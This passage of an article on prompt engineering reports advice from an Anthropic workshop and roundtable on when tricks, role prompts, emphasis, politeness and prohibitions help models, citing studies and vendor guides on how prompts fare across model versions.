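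Anthropic now hires for this kind of testing. When an attendee teased Witten for writing "json" in lower case, he replied, "I'm not a software engineer, okay? I'm a prompt engineer." But Anthropic's 2026 job listing *Prompt Engineer, Agent Prompts & Evals* requires at least five years of software engineering and offers $320,000 to $405,000. The work includes writing prompts for Anthropic's products, building evaluations, helping product teams build their first ones, and catching regressions, where a new model does something worse than the old one, before users run into them. An unchanged prompt can stop working when the model changes, as every prompt that relied on a prefill did, but its test cases can usually be run again on the new model.

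## Tricks, roles and emphasis, and what better models make unnecessary

Prefills are one of several techniques that newer models have made unnecessary. According to Kennedy, Witten said at the roundtable that prompt writers will need hacks less and less as models improve. An attendee at the workshop had described pasting whole tracebacks, the error listings programs print when they crash, into Claude without explanation and getting back the fix. Until recently this had taken a lot of explaining, and the attendee wondered whether it counted as prompt engineering. Witten thought it sounded "more like the model being good".

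A trick is wording that a writer adds to improve the output without telling the model anything more about the task. A writer can spot one by deleting it and asking what a colleague doing the job would no longer know. The prompt for the test-tube photograph, as Witten read it out, began with the words "high performing validated AI model". A colleague would know just as much about the tubes without those words. But a sentence explaining that all the labels should show the same number, and that one had a digit missing, would have told the colleague more about the task.

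Instructions about method are harder to classify. "Think step by step" fits almost any problem, so it counts as a trick. Witten also used "trick" for extracting quotes before writing a summary, but that is closer to an ordinary instruction because it only makes sense for some tasks.

### Why tricks wear out

Briefread's *AI prompt engineering*, a summary of the roundtable that doesn't name the speakers, says techniques that once worked may become unnecessary because developers train models to incorporate them, which explains Witten's prediction. Knight, in *prompt engineering 101*, likewise notes that many effective hacks ended up in the models' training.

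A trick contains nothing specific to one task, so the same words can help many people with many tasks. A developer who hears of them can train the next model to behave as though they were always in the prompt, and typing them then adds little. Facts about a particular task remain useful in a prompt because the developer never had them. For example, Claude could not have learned from training that Gordie's medication service was open around the clock.

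Asking for step-by-step reasoning is the clearest example of a prompting technique that better models make unnecessary, since the newest models reason this way without being asked. As recently as 2024, Anthropic's *Let Claude think* warned that Claude had no way to think privately.

If the argument is right, the writer's remaining job is to identify and supply what only the writer knows. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests having Claude interview the user about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would change the design most. According to Briefread, the roundtable had already discussed future models that would draw information out of their users, making prompting more like consulting an expert.

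The argument has gaps, though, because developers can only train in tricks that somebody has already found, and people need new ones as models reach harder problems. In one of the 2026 cryptography prompts that Willison reproduces, the researchers warn that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and so don't try. They were using one of the strongest models in existence and still thought it needed a good deal of encouragement.

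Training can also take away a default that people liked. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that these models followed instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so customers who liked getting more than they asked for might now have to request it. Asking for an analytics dashboard worked less well than also asking for as many relevant features as possible. For web pages, Anthropic suggested adding "Don't hold back. Give it your all." That is a trick, and Anthropic was recommending it for what were then its newest models. The need for tricks may well fall over the years, but it won't necessarily fall with every release.

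### Roles with and without information

Witten told the workshop that the only thing he ever put in the system prompt was a role, such as "you are this, you are that". Whether a role is a trick depends on what it contains, so this practice doesn't necessarily conflict with his expectation that tricks would fade.

For Charlie's tweets, Witten typed a role saying that Claude was an AI influencer who writes engaging posts about new models and releases. This gives Claude the subject and the kind of account. Charlie hadn't mentioned the account until Witten asked whether the tweets were for Anthropic or an influencer, and the difference matters because a company would hardly post in an influencer's voice. The ownership line for Claude Fable 5.2 is also a role that gives practical information, since an owner may reorganise code that a visitor should leave alone.

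Little evidence supports giving the model a role that only flatters it. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the wording of prompts at the Wharton School for *Prompting Science Report 1*. Their standard setup included a system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant". They found no evidence that removing this prompt noticeably changed average performance, though it may have changed the answers to particular questions. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that personas can measurably affect accuracy, but that the effects vary with the model, task and persona, and are not reliably beneficial.

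So there is no good reason to expect "you are an expert mathematician" to improve a model's mathematics. But these findings concern whether answers are correct, and Witten used the influencer role to set a tone. According to Briefread's summary, the roundtable participants thought a role can be useful but shouldn't replace the details of the task. Witten's prompt met that standard because it also included sample documents and tweets.

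### Should a model pretend to be a teacher?

Askell objected to many role prompts because they are false. According to Kennedy, she advised against lying to models, which were becoming more aware of how people use them. Instead of "Pretend you are a teacher grading a quiz", she would tell the model that she needed help grading a quiz and describe the job. Her objection was practical as well as moral, since a writer who describes the wrong task can't expect good work on the real one.

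Hershey agreed that the writer should describe the actual situation. If the model is a support chatbot writing on a company's behalf in a pop-up window on a product website, the writer should say so in the prompt. The writer can also tell the model that it is a language model.

Witten pushed back with the example of grading charts. He thought you could explain the task effectively by telling the model to grade a chart the way a high school teacher would. Most people roughly know the standard behind school grades, including how much better an A is than a C, and writing it out would take many sentences.

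The two positions are compatible if the writer words the comparison honestly. "Grade this chart as a high school teacher would" truthfully describes what the writer wants and keeps the comparison Witten was defending. "You are a high school teacher, and a pupil made this chart" is false, and it may lead the model to do things nobody asked for, such as making allowances for the pupil's age or praising effort.

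Even an honest comparison can convey the wrong standard. A chart with a title and labelled axes might earn an A at school and still be useless to a board deciding whether to close a factory. Teachers also differ in how strictly they mark. While Witten was repairing the translation grader, someone asked whether to tell Claude to be extra critical, as if marking graduate work. He was busy typing and never came back to the question. But he recommended including examples for each grade, with explanations, and with those the writer wouldn't need to find a teacher who shares the standard.

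### Emphasis

Witten told an attendee at his workshop with Neuwirth that exclamation marks emphasise things to the model just as they do to people. He said that capitals, or a plain statement that something is extremely important, also have some effect. The attendee had looked at code for a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and doubted that exclamation marks did anything because they seemed to merge with the neighbouring word. Witten replied only that the output was different when he used them. When someone asked whether yelling would stop Claude from explaining its JSON, he said "probably, but I don't know", and added that he didn't yell much.

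Emphasis can convey useful information, so it isn't always a trick. Gordie's prompt had eight numbered rules, and an exclamation mark on one of them could show which mattered most, but only if the other seven have no emphasis. Dan's prompt repeated its demand for JSON so many times that Claude could hardly have learned anything new from another repetition.

A reason usually gives the model more information than emphasis, which only shows that the writer feels strongly. In the Claude 4 guide, Anthropic contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can generalise from the explanation, presumably to other symbols the engine can't pronounce.

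Shouting in a prompt can do harm with newer models. In *Official Claude Prompting*, prosperinai quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 4.5 responds more strongly to the system prompt than its predecessors. Developers had written lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because older models didn't use their tools often enough. With the same line, Opus 4.5 may use the tool too often, so Anthropic recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead. Witten had predicted that tricks would become unnecessary, and this one became harmful. He rarely shouts in his prompts, and a writer who did the same would have had little to fix.

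### Politeness and typos

Politeness is easier to test than emphasis, and Meincke and colleagues tested it on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked each of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions 100 times with each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

The researchers counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, and more than half the time. Only one of the six comparisons between the polite and commanding versions showed a clear difference. The share of questions that GPT-4o-mini got right more than half the time was 6.6 percentage points higher when the prompt said "please".

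On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two wordings, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. These are the extremes of a large set, but with 100 runs for each wording they are far too big to be luck. Across the whole set, the differences between wordings largely cancelled out. A writer who adds "please" to a prompt that fails on one test case could therefore see a large improvement and learn nothing about whether it will help with the next case.

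This is awkward for Witten's comparison between a model and a person. A physicist might resent being given an order but would still know the physics. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes language models as "cajoled, not programmed" and notes that they can be extremely sensitive to details that have no obvious reason to matter. The argument about training doesn't cover such effects either, because a developer can't train a trick into a model if it helps with one question and hurts with another. But someone writing a prompt can't use an effect that nobody can predict, and will probably gain more by spending the time adding missing information.

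The study's result on formatting supports that advice. The standard prompt included a line specifying how the model should word its answer. Without that line, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The share answered correctly more than half the time hardly changed, so the line seems to have made the models more consistent without making them more knowledgeable. Unlike "please", the line also gave the models information about the task.

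Neither model was the most advanced available even in early 2025, and neither reasoned before answering. Each question had four possible answers, so the results can't show whether a courteous prompt produces a more courteous email, or whether tone matters over hours of work. Tone also affects cost. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that impolite prompts led to about 14 extra tokens on average, which cost $0.000168 each time, or $1.68 for ten thousand documents.

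Some polite phrasing does change the task. When developers who wanted changes made asked "can you suggest some changes", the Claude 4 models sometimes only suggested them. A colleague would often hear the same words as a tactful instruction. Anthropic recommended naming the action, as in "Change this function to improve its performance", and a writer can still put "please" in front of that.

Fixing typos rarely gives a model new information, so by the same definition Witten's habit of doing it is mostly a trick. He told the workshop only that it "definitely doesn't hurt", and it probably helps mainly because it makes the writer reread the prompt.

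### Prohibitions and the three personas

Witten's advice on prohibitions came from a prompt that designers used to interview simulated customers. The prompt defined three personas and a typed command for switching between them. One persona, Sam, wanted to save money on medication, and another, Joe, preferred convenience. When Witten asked Sam how he found the best prices, Claude began its answer with "As Sam", which no customer would say.

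Witten told Claude to put the persona's name in brackets before each reply. This resembles how he handled the JSON announcement, since it gives Claude a harmless place to do what it was going to do anyway. In a fresh conversation, Claude no longer wrote "As Sam", but it still introduced itself with a phrase like "as someone who". He then added that Claude didn't need to say too much about its persona and should just stay in character, and the next answer was much better.

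An attendee asked whether instructions should be phrased negatively. Witten said positive wording was a little better and admitted he had no good reason for mixing the two in what he had just typed. He thought a prohibition should be stated once and lightly. Repeatedly insisting on no elephants might make elephants more likely, he said, just as a parent who keeps saying there are no prunes invites an argument about prunes. He didn't test this at the workshop, and one improved answer from Sam doesn't show whether the light prohibition or the instruction to stay in character made the difference.

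A positive instruction also contains more information. Anthropic's Claude 4 guide advises replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for smoothly flowing paragraphs. Ruling out markdown, a notation for headings and lists, doesn't specify what the writer would like instead. Yet the same guide offers a longer sample prompt against bullet points that contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER" in capitals. Some prohibitions are also the shortest way to say something, such as Charlie's three-word ban on hashtags, which Claude obeyed.

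Witten had first suggested writing a separate prompt for each persona and letting code choose between them. He said this was off the top of his head, because he hadn't worked much with several personas at once. Separate prompts would keep Joe's preferences out of Sam's, so nobody would have to tell Claude not to mix them up. But the owner was working in an ordinary chat window and would have had to build an application first. The owner also liked to have the personas talk to each other. When the owner asked how a second thread might tie separate conversations together, Witten didn't have a great answer.

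### Old prompts on new models

Old prompts tend to accumulate fixes for models their users have since replaced. Conversion System's *Claude Fable 5 prompting* relays Anthropic's advice that one short, plain instruction can now replace the long lists of rules earlier models needed, and that overly prescriptive old prompts can lower output quality. The Claude Code team's decision to cut its own prohibitions is consistent with this advice.

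OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.5. It tells developers to treat the model as a new family and start fresh with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires. They can then adjust it against representative examples. Anthropic's main guide now points to separate pages for different models, and the page for Claude Fable 5.2 covers prompts designed for its predecessors.

Deleting a line and rerunning the test cases is a reasonable way to find leftover tricks, but it can also remove facts that the test cases don't cover. A rule about what to do with a picture of a goat will look useless if no test case includes one. Before deleting a line, it helps to find out why someone added it. "You MUST respond ONLY in JSON" was probably added to correct an old model's behavior. "Never offer appointments on the 14th" in a clinic's prompt looks just as arbitrary, but the clinic may be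 closed that day.
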